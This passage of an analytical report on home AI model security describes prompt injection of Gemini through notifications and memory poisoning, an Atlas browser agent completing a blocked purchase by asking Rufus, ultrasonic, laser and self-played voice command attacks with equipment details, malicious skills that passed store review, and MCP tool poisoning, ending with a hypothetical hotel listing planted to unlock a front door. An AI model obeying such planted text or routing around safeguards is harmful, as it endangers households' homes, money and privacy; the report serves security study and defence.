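False messages may be the most serious of these effects for a household. For example, Gemini might read out a message, apparently from the listener's partner, asking them to leave the back door unlocked for a plumber. A smart lock that refuses voice commands would not prevent this, because the listener would unlock the door by hand. Yair thinks victims would very likely comply because they trust both the contact and the assistant, but he did not measure this either.

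The "yes" to the wrong question gave attackers access to devices connected to Google Home. Yair describes in detail opening a window, and SafeBreach also lists boilers and lights. These are the same devices as in the calendar study, so the new work shows that attackers could still produce the earlier effects by another method. They could also open web pages again.

Yair got the phone to join a Zoom meeting and stream the user's video, but he simulated one step of the attack. Gemini opened an address on SafeBreach's own domain, which Google rated as safe, and the address redirected the phone to Zoom. The redirect came from a local server that Yair had set the test phone to use in place of SafeBreach's real website, which has never redirected visitors to Zoom. The experiment shows that Gemini would follow such a redirect without asking the user. Yair did not test whether an attacker could get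 a safe rating for a hostile site, though he argues that this would not be hard.

He also saved a false fact to Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar team had failed to do. Yair suspects that Google guarded memory more strictly than other tools. A request the user had apparently approved got past this guard too, and Gemini stored the user's name as "Danny". Gemini displayed a notice when Rehberger poisoned its memory, but a driver would probably miss a notice like that.

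A wrong name is harmless, but the memory is tied to the user's Google account, not to the phone. SafeBreach warns that a fact planted through a phone notification could therefore affect what Gemini does on the same person's tablet, computer or smart speaker, though the study describes no test on a second device. If the warning is right, a household could get strange answers from the kitchen speaker because of a text message that one resident received weeks earlier and has since deleted.

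The last effect was that Gemini agreed to a recurring task of reading the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The study does not show that those messages reached an attacker, so this was not in itself a leak. The danger is that Gemini would take in new notifications every evening, any of which could carry further instructions, and the victim would no longer have to ask it a question first.

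### The fix and the record of harm

Google treated the report as a high priority. On 14 November 2025, 89 days after Yair submitted it, the company confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. SafeBreach then waited more than six months before publishing.

Google says the fix works, but SafeBreach does not report a retest. SafeBreach also mentions no change to the consent check, so a message that got past the classifier might still exploit the same gap. SafeBreach argues that such fixes will remain insufficient as long as one model receives trusted instructions and outside text together. An assistant that reads messages aloud has to take in outside text, and Yair told the news site Dark Reading, in a remark quoted by Jungco, that "all external input is a potential instruction."

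The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside the research. Even so, the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classes the work as an incident because of the harm it could have caused. Anyone using entries in such a monitor to count how often assistants injure people will therefore include some laboratory demonstrations.

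### Little public testing of other assistants

Rehberger's work, the calendar attacks, Miggo's leak of private meetings and Yair's notifications all concerned Gemini. There seems to be no comparable public demonstration against Alexa+, the new Siri or Home Assistant. Gemini therefore has the longest list of known weaknesses, but outsiders have also tested its fixes more than any other assistant's, so the list can't be used to rank the makers by safety.

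Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted in June 2026 that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use. Apple released it that September, and no public attack on it appears to have followed. Siri does have the capabilities an attack would need. It can now read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) describes deeper access to the phone than the old Siri had. According to EFF, Siri could already read incoming messages aloud through headphones or in a car, so a route like the one Yair used may exist on iPhones, though nobody seems to have shown publicly whether it works.

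The nearest result for Apple concerns a different component, the small language model that runs on Apple devices and that other companies' apps can use. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, got past Apple's filters and made the model produce output of their choosing, such as an insult to the user, in 76% of trials with 100 random prompts. The Gemini studies gave no comparable success rate. RSAC warned that an attacker might reach health data or family videos through a vulnerable app, but it did not demonstrate this.

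RSAC reported the problem on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign of misuse. SecurityWeek links Apple's on-device AI to both Siri and writing tools, but the researchers did not attack spoken Siri or any device in a home. The Siri released in September also runs on a newer generation of models, so the 76% figure cannot be applied to it.

BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, a review from July 2026, found no widely known, unpatched way to take over a current Alexa device remotely, and found that new disclosures had become rarer since 2022. However, most of the attacks it covers needed physical access to the speaker or a victim who clicked on a malicious link. None targeted the language model in Alexa+, so the decline in disclosures is weak evidence about the security of Alexa+.

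The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025) reported that Amazon tested Alexa+ by attacking it, a practice known as red-teaming. The article's examples of what could go wrong included a teenager hijacking the assistant and an oven turning on and starting a fire. Internal testing can remove many weaknesses before release, but it does not let outsiders compare Alexa+ with Gemini.

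Two attacks on other Amazon products come close. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates memory poisoning on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to make their own AI agents. It did not involve Alexa+. In work presented at Black Hat in August 2026, the security company Zenity had OpenAI's Atlas browser agent put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, the shopping chatbot that now shares Alexa's name, to do it. Rufus complied without any planted instructions, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. As in Yair's case, the system accepted words in the user's session as the user's own decision.

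The same study found more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Researchers at Aim Security had earlier used a single email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Since so many companies' products have had weaknesses, it would be surprising if Alexa+ and Siri had none.

Home Assistant is harder to study as a single target because its set-up varies so much between households. An attack that works on one installation might fail on another, and a household with an unusual set-up may be the only one able to test that set-up.

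## Experiments with sound

The attacks on Gemini all arrived as text, in an invitation, an email or a notification. Home assistants also take in sound from anyone within range of their microphones, including a neighbour at an open window. Since 2017, researchers have found several ways to give a smart speaker commands that residents do not hear or do not recognise as an attack. Most of these experiments show unauthorised use of an assistant rather than prompt injection, because the commands are ordinary ones, such as opening the garage door.

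### What speaker recognition verifies

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that smart speakers in effect treat anyone close enough to be heard as a legitimate user, and rely on walls and locked doors to keep attackers away. Speaker recognition offers limited protection. It mainly personalises answers, and it was off by default on the Google Home and Alexa speakers that the researchers tested. These speakers refused to let unfamiliar voices buy things but let them unlock doors.

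Phones were stricter, but they compared only the wake word with the owner's voice. An iPhone or Android phone that had learned a woman's voice would carry out a command in a man's voice as long as her voice had spoken the wake word. An attacker did not need a recording of her. The researchers tried the 18 English voices of an online speech synthesiser and found one that passed as the owner on each of the four phones and tablets they tested. A match therefore showed only that the wake word had sounded roughly like the owner, not that a living person had spoken or who had spoken the rest of the sentence. Alexa+ and Gemini for Home may check voices differently from these older products.

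Some locks also require a spoken PIN, which anyone in earshot can learn. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts. Google left checking PINs to the lock makers, and one popular lock set no limit on attempts. A program unlocked the door by reading four-digit codes aloud to a Google Home. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 codes would take about 36 hours.

### Ultrasound

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice commands at frequencies above 20 kilohertz, beyond human hearing. They used amplitude modulation, in which the strength of a steady high-pitched tone, the carrier, rises and falls with the speech. A microphone should respond in proportion to the incoming sound, and a filter should then remove everything above the audible range. But real microphones also respond slightly to the square of the signal. If the incoming signal is s, the output is roughly

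A·s + B·s²

where A and B depend on the hardware. Call the speech m(t) and the carrier frequency f. The attacker transmits

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

and squaring it gives

s² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft)

The filter removes the second term, which is at twice the carrier frequency. The first term expands to ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², which contains the original speech and some distortion. The microphone turns an inaudible command into an audible one before speech recognition begins, so the method depends more on the hardware than on which company's assistant is running.

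The team tested 16 devices with seven speech recognition systems, and nearly all of them accepted commands. The maximum working distance varied by device from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres. An Amazon Echo 1.65 metres away woke and accepted a command to open the back door. In the same month, Song and Mittal (2017) reported success in *Inaudible Voice Commands* against an Echo and an Android phone at 2 to 3 metres.

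Turning up the volume does not extend the range much, because a loudspeaker driven hard distorts the signal as the microphone does and starts playing the command audibly. According to Sugawara and colleagues, a later team spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers and still reached only about 7.6 metres in open space. Background noise also makes the attack less reliable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an Apple Watch obeyed a command to turn on airplane mode every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. Their portable version, a phone with less than $3 of added parts, worked at up to 27 centimetres, which is enough to reach a phone on the next café table but not a speaker across a kitchen.

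In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) send the ultrasound through solid material instead of air, aiming to remove the limits of distance and line of sight. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the speech, so their system adjusts each command for the material and the distance. If this works in ordinary buildings, it would matter most in flats, where neighbours share walls and floors.

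Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus already resisted most of their attempts, apparently by accident of its design. EarArray, a software defence for devices with several microphones, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected 99% of inaudible commands. Liu and colleagues propose an ultrasonic signal that jams inaudible commands without affecting normal speech.

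### Laser light

Sugawara and colleagues used light instead of sound. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening over a microphone. Light striking the chip inside produces an electric current, which the circuit treats as sound. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, the microphone still responded to light on its diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound. They think the light makes the membrane vibrate.

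All 17 devices tested were vulnerable at close range. The laser power needed ranged from half a milliwatt for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung phone. American rules allow 5 milliwatts for an ordinary laser pointer. At that power, with a telephoto lens, the researchers controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor available. They counted a success only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row, so these distances are conservative.

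In a more realistic test, they sent a command from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window, to a Google Home standing upright on a fourth-floor window sill. The cheapest version of the equipment used laser pointers sold at three for $18, a driver costing about $300 and a $30 amplifier.

A laser needs a clear path to the microphone, so a curtain or a bookshelf would block it. Thick fabric over the microphone opening may also block it. A resident might notice the spot of light, the speaker's indicator light or its spoken reply, although an attacker can turn down the volume first. An invisible infrared beam worked at 30 centimetres, and for safety the team did not try it from farther away.

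The researchers told Google, Amazon, Apple and others before they published. They suggested building new devices with a barrier that lets sound but not light reach the microphone. Software could also detect a narrow beam by comparing the signals from a smart speaker's microphones, since the beam would reach only one of them while a voice would reach them all. But the team lit up an entire Google Home from 10 metres with a modified laser flashlight, so a wide beam might avoid detection.

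### A speaker that commands itself

In the ultrasound and laser attacks, the attacker had to bring equipment near the smart speaker or within sight of it. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could pair a phone with the Echo, which took about 25 seconds in the house and required no PIN, and then stream the commands over Bluetooth. The attacker could also publish a skill that played a radio station and persuade people to open it. The radio method could reach many homes at once, but the researchers ran their main tests over Bluetooth.

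An Echo lowers its volume once it detects the wake word, which cut off longer commands. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up and roughly doubled the success rate. Using this flaw, they got an Echo Dot to control lights in 14 of 15 attempts, change a linked calendar in 8 of 9, call a chosen phone number in 11 of 15 and buy something in all 5. When Alexa asked for confirmation, the recording could also supply the "yes". Unlike Yair's later attack, this one needed no answer from the user.

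The three researchers took their own Echo to three households, whose members knew only that they were taking part in usability tests. In every home, they paired a device without being noticed and later gave commands from outside, in two cases from 8 metres away through two walls. Everyone in the same room and most people in the next room heard the commands, but people two rooms away did not. An attacker would therefore want the residents to be asleep or out.

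In another test, a malicious skill posed as Alexa, captured all 41 requests and gave plausible answers. Everyone noticed that the replies were slow and blamed a bug. Only one person restarted the device. This somewhat supports Yair's untested assumption that users dismiss odd behaviour as a glitch, although three households are a very small sample.

The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. The flaws were still open in November, with fixes planned for December. BGR's 2026 review of Alexa attacks is consistent with those fixes having been released.

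### Commands inside videos and broadcasts

In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu presented a way to send inaudible commands through the household's own devices. Ordinary loudspeakers can play sounds up to about 22 kilohertz, and most adults hear little above 16, which leaves a band 6 kilohertz wide. The modulation used in DolphinAttack needs at least 12 kilohertz because it produces two copies of the speech, one on each side of the carrier. NUIT transmits only one copy, so it fits in the narrower band. An attacker could hide the signal in a video, an app or a website, and a laptop playing it could command an Alexa speaker up to 4.6 metres away.

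An attack could also come from the phone's own speaker, but the phone mutes or lowers its sound after the wake word, which leaves very little time for the command. The whole exchange could stay silent only with Siri, because its reply volume was separate from the volume of other media. The researchers' proposed detection software made no errors in simulation, but they could not install it on commercial assistants. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kilohertz because children can hear them, so a child might notice a sound that the parents miss.

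Broadcasters can use commands that viewers can hear. In 2017, Burger King ran a television advertisement containing Google's wake phrase and a question about the Whopper, so that smart speakers in viewers' homes would read out a description of the burger.

Amazon has a defence against broadcasts that trigger Echo devices. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) found a list of 50 acoustic fingerprints, short signatures of known recordings, in the software of a first-generation Echo. Amazon updated the list about once a week, mostly with its own current advertisements, and checked audio against a larger list on its servers. If many Echos send the same sound at the same moment, Amazon can also tell them to stop listening. These measures suit a national broadcast but would do little against a recording aimed at one household.

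### How often speakers wake by accident

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television from 12 series to smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for a total of 536 hours. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the team checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words of dialogue. At that rate, a home with the television on for four hours would have nearly four accidental activations a day. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of all activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record a sensitive part of a conversation. According to the team's project page, these results replace its earlier, preliminary figures.

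Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers with television, news and speech recordings. They played each 24-hour sample twice, replayed every suspicious moment ten times, and discarded cases in which someone had actually said the wake word or something derived from it. The table gives the results for 13 days of English audio.

| Wake word | Accidental activations found | Roughly one per |
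|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

The rates are approximate because the counts combine two playings of each sample and leave out activations that never recurred. Many activations may be missing, since Dubois and colleagues found that most of their accidental activations did not happen consistently when they repeated the audio.

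Many of the phrases that woke the speakers by mistake sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". To look for more, Schönherr and colleagues compared 50,000 words with each wake word by counting the sounds they would have to replace, delete or insert to turn one into the other. They gave more weight to changes that made more difference to a speech recogniser. With these weights, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the speaker, compared with 17 when every change had equal weight. A manufacturer could use the same method to test a wake word before selling the product. The team recommends wake words of two words, although the single word "Echo" did well.

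They also found the threshold in the Echo's software. It was normally 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell to 0.43 while the device was playing music or on a call. The lower threshold presumably helps people interrupt a song, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

After the speaker wakes, a more powerful recogniser on the maker's servers checks the wake word again. If this check finds no wake word, the Echo stops within a second or two, but it has already uploaded at least 1 to 2 seconds of audio. If it also detects the wake word by mistake, the upload can easily last 10 seconds or more. The second check missed about half of the accidental activations, depending on the wake word, but only 8 of 197 for Cortana.

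Both studies counted activations but did not measure how often they led to actions. One did in 2018, when an Echo sent a private conversation to one of its owner's contacts. A language model accepts looser wording than the older assistants did, so it might find requests in more of what it overhears. Or it might be better at recognising that nobody is talking to it. Both studies predate the rebuilt assistants, so their results can't show which is true.

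### Hidden audio for models that take in speech directly

Some newer models process sound directly instead of reading a transcript, which allows prompt injection in the strict sense through audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method that steers a model by changing a recording in ways people are not meant to notice. The attacker controls only the audio, not the user's request. The method estimates which small changes push the model towards the attacker's goal, and trains the sound against many conversations so that it also works in new ones. It also makes the model give the planted sound more weight than the rest of its context.

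An assistant that transcribes speech before passing it to its language model would be less exposed to attacks through sound, because the model receives only words. An attacker would have to make the transcriber produce the wrong words.

AudioHijack alters audio data, and there seem to be no published success rates for playing the altered sounds to a home assistant through a loudspeaker. Earlier work suggests that playing them aloud could make the attack less effective. Esposito and colleagues describe an older attack that could make software transcribe almost any recording as a chosen sentence when it received the file directly, but the attack did not work over the air. Loudspeakers, echoes and background noise alter the tiny changes on which such attacks depend.

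The researchers also tested songs containing hidden commands on an Echo. When a separate loudspeaker close by played the songs, 83.5% of the samples woke the Echo at the best settings reported. When the Echo played the songs itself, at most 16% of the samples for any song and setting woke it, and at most 2% got it to carry out the whole command. Even the samples that had worked succeeded only about 15% of the time when replayed.

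Results on digital files could still matter in a home if an assistant opened a voice message or a video as a file, because the sound would then never pass through the room.

### From the laboratory to the living room

| Study | Greatest distance | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.65 m from an Echo | An ultrasonic loudspeaker facing the microphone |
| Sugawara and colleagues | 110 m indoors, 75 m between buildings | A clear view of the microphone |
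| Esposito and colleagues | 8 m through two walls, by Bluetooth | A short visit beforehand, and nobody listening |
| Xia and colleagues | 4.6 m between devices | A resident who plays the attacker's video, app or website |

A stranger in the street could not use DolphinAttack on a smart speaker in the middle of a house. The attacker would have to be in the room or leave a device there, and someone with that access could often just speak to the assistant when nobody was home. Ultrasound lets the attacker give commands while residents are present. In the laboratory, the researchers aimed at the most responsive microphone. A speaker behind a fruit bowl in a room with the radio on would be harder to command.

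The laser works from far away and through a closed window, but only on a speaker that the attacker can see. For most homes, that makes it a targeted attack by someone willing to set up a tripod, even though sending a calendar invitation or text message would be free. NUIT fits ordinary life better, because people play strangers' videos every day and the attacker does not have to be nearby. But the video has to play within a few metres of the speaker, and the assistant must have permission to do something harmful.

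Newer devices may respond differently to all of these attacks. The first-generation Echo Plus accepted commands from a 5-milliwatt laser at 110 metres, but the second generation did so only at 50 metres. Two iPhone models running Siri could also differ greatly in their response to ultrasound. The physical effects remain, but the distances in the table apply to particular products, most of them at least six years old.

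The tests of accidental activation simplified the home in other ways. Dubois and colleagues put the speakers in an insulated cabinet, and Schönherr and colleagues put theirs in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from the loudspeaker. Scripted dialogue is also clearer than family members talking over one another. Schönherr and colleagues also used a more realistic sample, 24 hours of recordings from dinner parties in people's homes. "Alexa" had one accidental activation, "OK Google" seven and "Amazon" ten. One day of audio is too little to rank the wake words, but Google's speaker activated more than twice as often during these dinners as in five days of television.

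## Audits of third-party skills and connected services

Unlike the ultrasound and laser attacks, an attack by a company that publishes a skill needs no equipment near the house, because the assistant sends the user's words to the company and speaks the company's replies aloud. Researchers have studied this risk mostly by posing as such a company and trying to get bad apps into Amazon's and Google's stores.

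### What a third party gains

*SkillFence* (2022) describes how Alexa enabled a skill automatically when the user asked for it by name, then passed everything the user said to that skill while it was running. The skill's replies came from the same loudspeaker as Alexa's, normally in Alexa's voice, so the user could not tell by ear whether Amazon or an unknown developer was asking a question. The skill's code usually ran on a server the developer controlled, and the developer could rewrite it after Amazon's review.

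Linking an account gives the assistant a token for that account, and a service on Alexa+ can in turn ask for the user's location, email address and name, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*. The service does not get full access to the user's Amazon account, and a restaurant service cannot use the link to operate the lights. The larger risk is that once the assistant holds tokens for a dozen companies, anything that misleads it can cause it to misuse any of them.

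Amazon tells service providers that, for linked accounts, Alexa+ uses the same access token for ordinary requests and for checkout. The token used to look up someone's bookings can therefore also be used to make a purchase, so Alexa+ has to rely on the questions it asks beforehand to prevent a lookup from becoming a purchase.

### Names that sound alike

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, fed Alexa's speech recogniser 11,460 recordings of Americans saying English words. It repeatedly misheard some words in the same way, so an attacker could predict the mistake and publish a skill under the name Alexa would hear instead. The researchers tried this on 27 names in a test environment that customers could not reach. For 25 of them, Alexa opened the attacker's skill at least once.

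*The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) gives the example of a user who asks for "Capital One", the bank, and gets a skill called "Capital Won", which could then ask for login details. An attacker could also aim the deception mostly at women, or at people from one region, by picking a mistake that Alexa made mainly with that group.

A squatting skill, whose name is chosen to capture requests meant for another skill, can work even when Alexa hears the user correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) reports a survey in which around 60% of users had said "please" when opening a skill, and 26% had put "my" before its name. A skill called "cat facts please" could therefore take requests meant for "cat facts". The researchers submitted five squatting skills to Amazon and one to Google, and all six passed review.

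### Apps that changed after approval

In *Smart Spies* (2019), the Berlin security company SR Labs got eight voice apps past review, four for Alexa and four for Google Home, and then changed what they did. Most posed as horoscope services. The phishing version gave a false error message so that the user thought it had closed. After a long silence, it announced a device update in a voice like the assistant's own and asked for the user's password. The eavesdropping version said goodbye but kept running and sent SR Labs a transcript of what people said next.

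*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) uses the term "voice masquerading attack" for a skill that pretends to close, and attributes the attack to users' mistaken ideas about how assistants switch between skills. A user who hears "goodbye" has little reason to suspect that anything is still listening, although the speaker's indicator light would stay on.

A year later, *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) reported that its researchers had changed the code and content of approved Alexa skills, and that the changes went undetected for a long time. They looked for other skills that exploited the same gaps and found none. They also checked skills with ratings below 2.0, in case malicious behaviour explained the scores, but users mainly complained that the skills were unavailable, out of date or slow. These findings are mildly reassuring, but the researchers point out that a developer could run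 a malicious version briefly and then switch back.

### How much the reviews missed

*Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested the stores' reviewers by submitting simple skills that broke the stores' published rules, for example by collecting personal data from children. Amazon certified all 234 skills it received, 193 of them at the first attempt. Google's reviewers were evidently stricter, but they still approved 148 of 381, more than a third.

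The researchers also tested 825 children's Alexa skills published by other developers and found 52 that broke the rules. Those 52 are better evidence of the danger to a household than the 234, because families could open them.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) was the largest audit and covered 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. In the American store, 9,948 skills shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, so a user who said that name could get a different developer's skill from the one they wanted. The team could publish a skill under a well-known company's name and change the code after approval. Of 1,146 skills that requested sensitive data, 23.3% had privacy policies that did not fully disclose the data requested. But the team found no systematic use of skill squatting by criminals.

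Amazon and Google removed SR Labs's apps and said they had added checks against such behaviour. After the 2021 study, Amazon also said it monitored skills already in the store. Neither company published enough for outsiders to measure the improvement. In June 2023, Google shut down all third-party conversational apps on Google Assistant. Amazon kept its skills and is now adding a second system alongside them.

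### What Amazon has launched for Alexa+

Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (23 July 2026) announced that service providers could connect to Alexa+ through MCP. It also announced a toolkit that lets device makers bring unusual features to Alexa+, such as the 30 cycles of an expensive washing machine. Customers could also use Amazon Wallet to pay outside companies with a card saved in their Amazon account.

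All of this was a developer preview. Amazon expected the first MCP brands, including Priceline, Lyft and Virgin Atlantic, to start building later in 2026. It requires developers to request access (*Build Alexa+ Add-ons*) and limits the programme to selected partners (*Build for Alexa+*). Services such as Expedia, Yelp and Thumbtack already worked with Alexa+ before the move to MCP.

In October, the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced an MCP integration. The title of Wilmot's *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (2026) suggests it was already working, but the company's announcement, *eDreams ODIGEO and Amazon Alexa Collaborate to Bring AI Travel Search* (2026), describes it in the future tense. By early December, no one seems to have publicly confirmed a live MCP service on Alexa+ or audited one.

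### How a service's text reaches the model

An MCP server is the program through which a company offers its functions. Amazon calls the package that connects such a server to Alexa+ an add-on. When the developer deploys the add-on, Alexa+ contacts the server and registers its functions, each with a name, a list of accepted inputs and a prose description. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), the model treats the description as trusted context. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in that description.

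Each answer from a connected service also brings that service's text into the assistant. Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle (Category MCP Add-ons)* includes a sample hotel search in which the server returns a list of hotels both as structured fields and as text. The list is empty in the sample, but a real one would contain names and descriptions written by hotels. Alexa+ composes its spoken reply from this result. Before it calls another function, it also reviews the conversation history and builds a new prompt from the details it extracts. Amazon does not explain whether this step would remove a planted instruction.

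Amazon's *Functional Requirements* encourage developers to let one function's output feed the next, so that Alexa+ can go from a search to the details to a booking. Without this, an assistant would struggle to act on a request like "book the second one". But it also means that a service's answers are meant to influence what the assistant does next, so Alexa+ has to confine that influence to the same service.

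### What Amazon reviews

Add-ons go through certification before customers can use them, and the rules address several of the old weaknesses. Under Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, developers must prove they may use a brand, which should make it much harder to publish under another company's name. Amazon rejects near-duplicates of existing add-ons, functions with inputs or actions unrelated to the service's purpose, and add-ons aimed at children. Before first use, an add-on must show a permission prompt that discloses what data the service will receive. For smart-home add-ons, Amazon advises developers to allow at least five business days for review, and longer if it has to test particular devices.

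Similar-sounding names should matter less with Alexa+, because it chooses a service that fits the request and users no longer have to name one. A dishonest developer would now have more to gain from a description that leads the model to choose its service over a competitor's. Amazon requires accurate descriptions, but a reviewer can recognise a false claim more easily than a phrase that makes a language model favour a service.

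The rules only partly close the gap that SR Labs used. Amazon states that Alexa+ refreshes its information about functions only when the developer redeploys the add-on, and according to its guide to the development stages, updates must go through certification again. Another Amazon guide mentions only redeployment, but the deploy command puts an add-on into a development stage, so customers should not get new descriptions until Amazon has reviewed them. This guards against a rug pull, in which a server changes what a function does after the user has agreed to it, but only if the change shows in the description.

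According to Amazon, Alexa+ sends each request to the third-party company's server and passes back the result. The company can change what that server returns at any time, as skill developers could in 2019, and so can anyone who breaks into it.

Amazon's policy mentions prompt injection once, where it requires social add-ons and others with user-generated content to have controls against it. The rules for bookings include no such requirement, although a hotel search could return guests' reviews.

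### What audits of MCP servers found

Programmers use most MCP servers to connect AI models to files, databases and company systems, not to home assistants. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Such automated scans can mistake a clumsy description for a malicious one, and they do not show whether anyone used the server.

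In another 2025 study, summarised in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Radosevich and Halloran got leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, to run malicious code and give away credentials through standard MCP servers. Those models are now several generations old. *MCPGuard* (2025) identifies a weakness that depends less on the model. Servers often pass model-generated inputs straight to the underlying software, so a crafted input can be run as a command.

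In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers running on the internet and probed 414 of them, finding 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the servers he probed, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard that account linking relies on to issue tokens. Across the confirmed servers, he counted 687 functions that could run system commands without access controls. Of the 464 servers found in one round, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later.

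Some servers, such as those that only report the weather, do not need a login, so the missing logins are less alarming than they look. Padilla examined the servers as an outside attacker would and did not measure how many try to attack their own users. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites researchers who built such servers and found them cheap to make and hard to detect.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) assembled a set of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, partly from public vulnerability records. The researchers also collected 100 server projects, but they included servers with previously reported flaws, so 45 in 100 is not a measure of how common vulnerable servers are.

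Few of these percentages would apply to a store that admits selected brands. Priceline's service is unlikely to disappear within three days, and Amazon's review should reject a travel service that offers to run system commands. Amazon also requires OAuth for linked accounts, although it accepts publicly accessible servers for add-ons that do not need a login.

The flaws inside servers carry over better, because Amazon invites companies to bring servers they built for other AI products, and any existing flaws would come with them. Amazon does require servers to check each input against the declared format, which should stop some crafted commands. The danger from returned text carries over completely, because it comes from how the model works. All the findings apply more directly to people who connect Home Assistant to an MCP server they found online, since no store has vetted that server.

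### A hotel listing that mentions the front door

Suppose a resident asks Alexa+ for a hotel in Seattle, and the orchestrator calls a booking service that returns three hotels. The owner of one has ended its description with a sentence telling the assistant to unlock the resident's front door for a luggage courier. The booking service is legitimate, has passed certification, and has only repeated what the hotel supplied.

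The service has no permission to use the lock, but this does not help because Alexa+ contacts the lock instead, using access the resident granted separately. This is the confused deputy problem that Rehberger found in Gemini.

Certification would not catch an instruction in a hotel's description either. Amazon's rule against unrelated actions applies to the functions a service declares, so a hotel service with a function for unlocking doors should fail certification. A sentence in a hotel's description is not a declared function, and it passes the format check because that field is supposed to contain prose.

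The permission for the lock should stop the attack. Alexa+ should unlock the door only if the resident personally asked it to, and the resident asked for a hotel. Neither the policy nor the functional requirements contain such a rule, but they govern outside developers, and this rule would have to be part of Alexa+ itself. Amazon may have built one without publishing it.

If it has not, the next barrier is a spoken PIN, on locks that require one. The hotel's owner does not know the PIN, so the resident would have to say it, and being asked for the door code during a hotel search should make the resident suspicious. Other actions have different barriers. The table assumes that the model follows the planted sentence.

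| Action named in the hotel's text | Check that applies | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | A spoken PIN, on some locks | The resident says the PIN |
| Buy a tour from another service | Alexa+ asks the user to confirm the purchase | The resident agrees |
| Cancel an existing booking | The service must obtain explicit confirmation | The resident agrees |
| Turn up the heating | None in the add-on rules | Nothing |
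| Read out a false customer-service number | None once the add-on is live | The resident rings it |

Payments have the clearest protection. Alexa+ handles the choice of card, the voice PIN and the confirmation, and Amazon forbids services from building their own payment screens. For shopping add-ons, purchases over $100 require a spoken "yes", a four-digit voice code and written confirmation. According to Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+*, users must also authorize an add-on to use Amazon Wallet by scanning a QR code or responding to a notification in the Alexa app.

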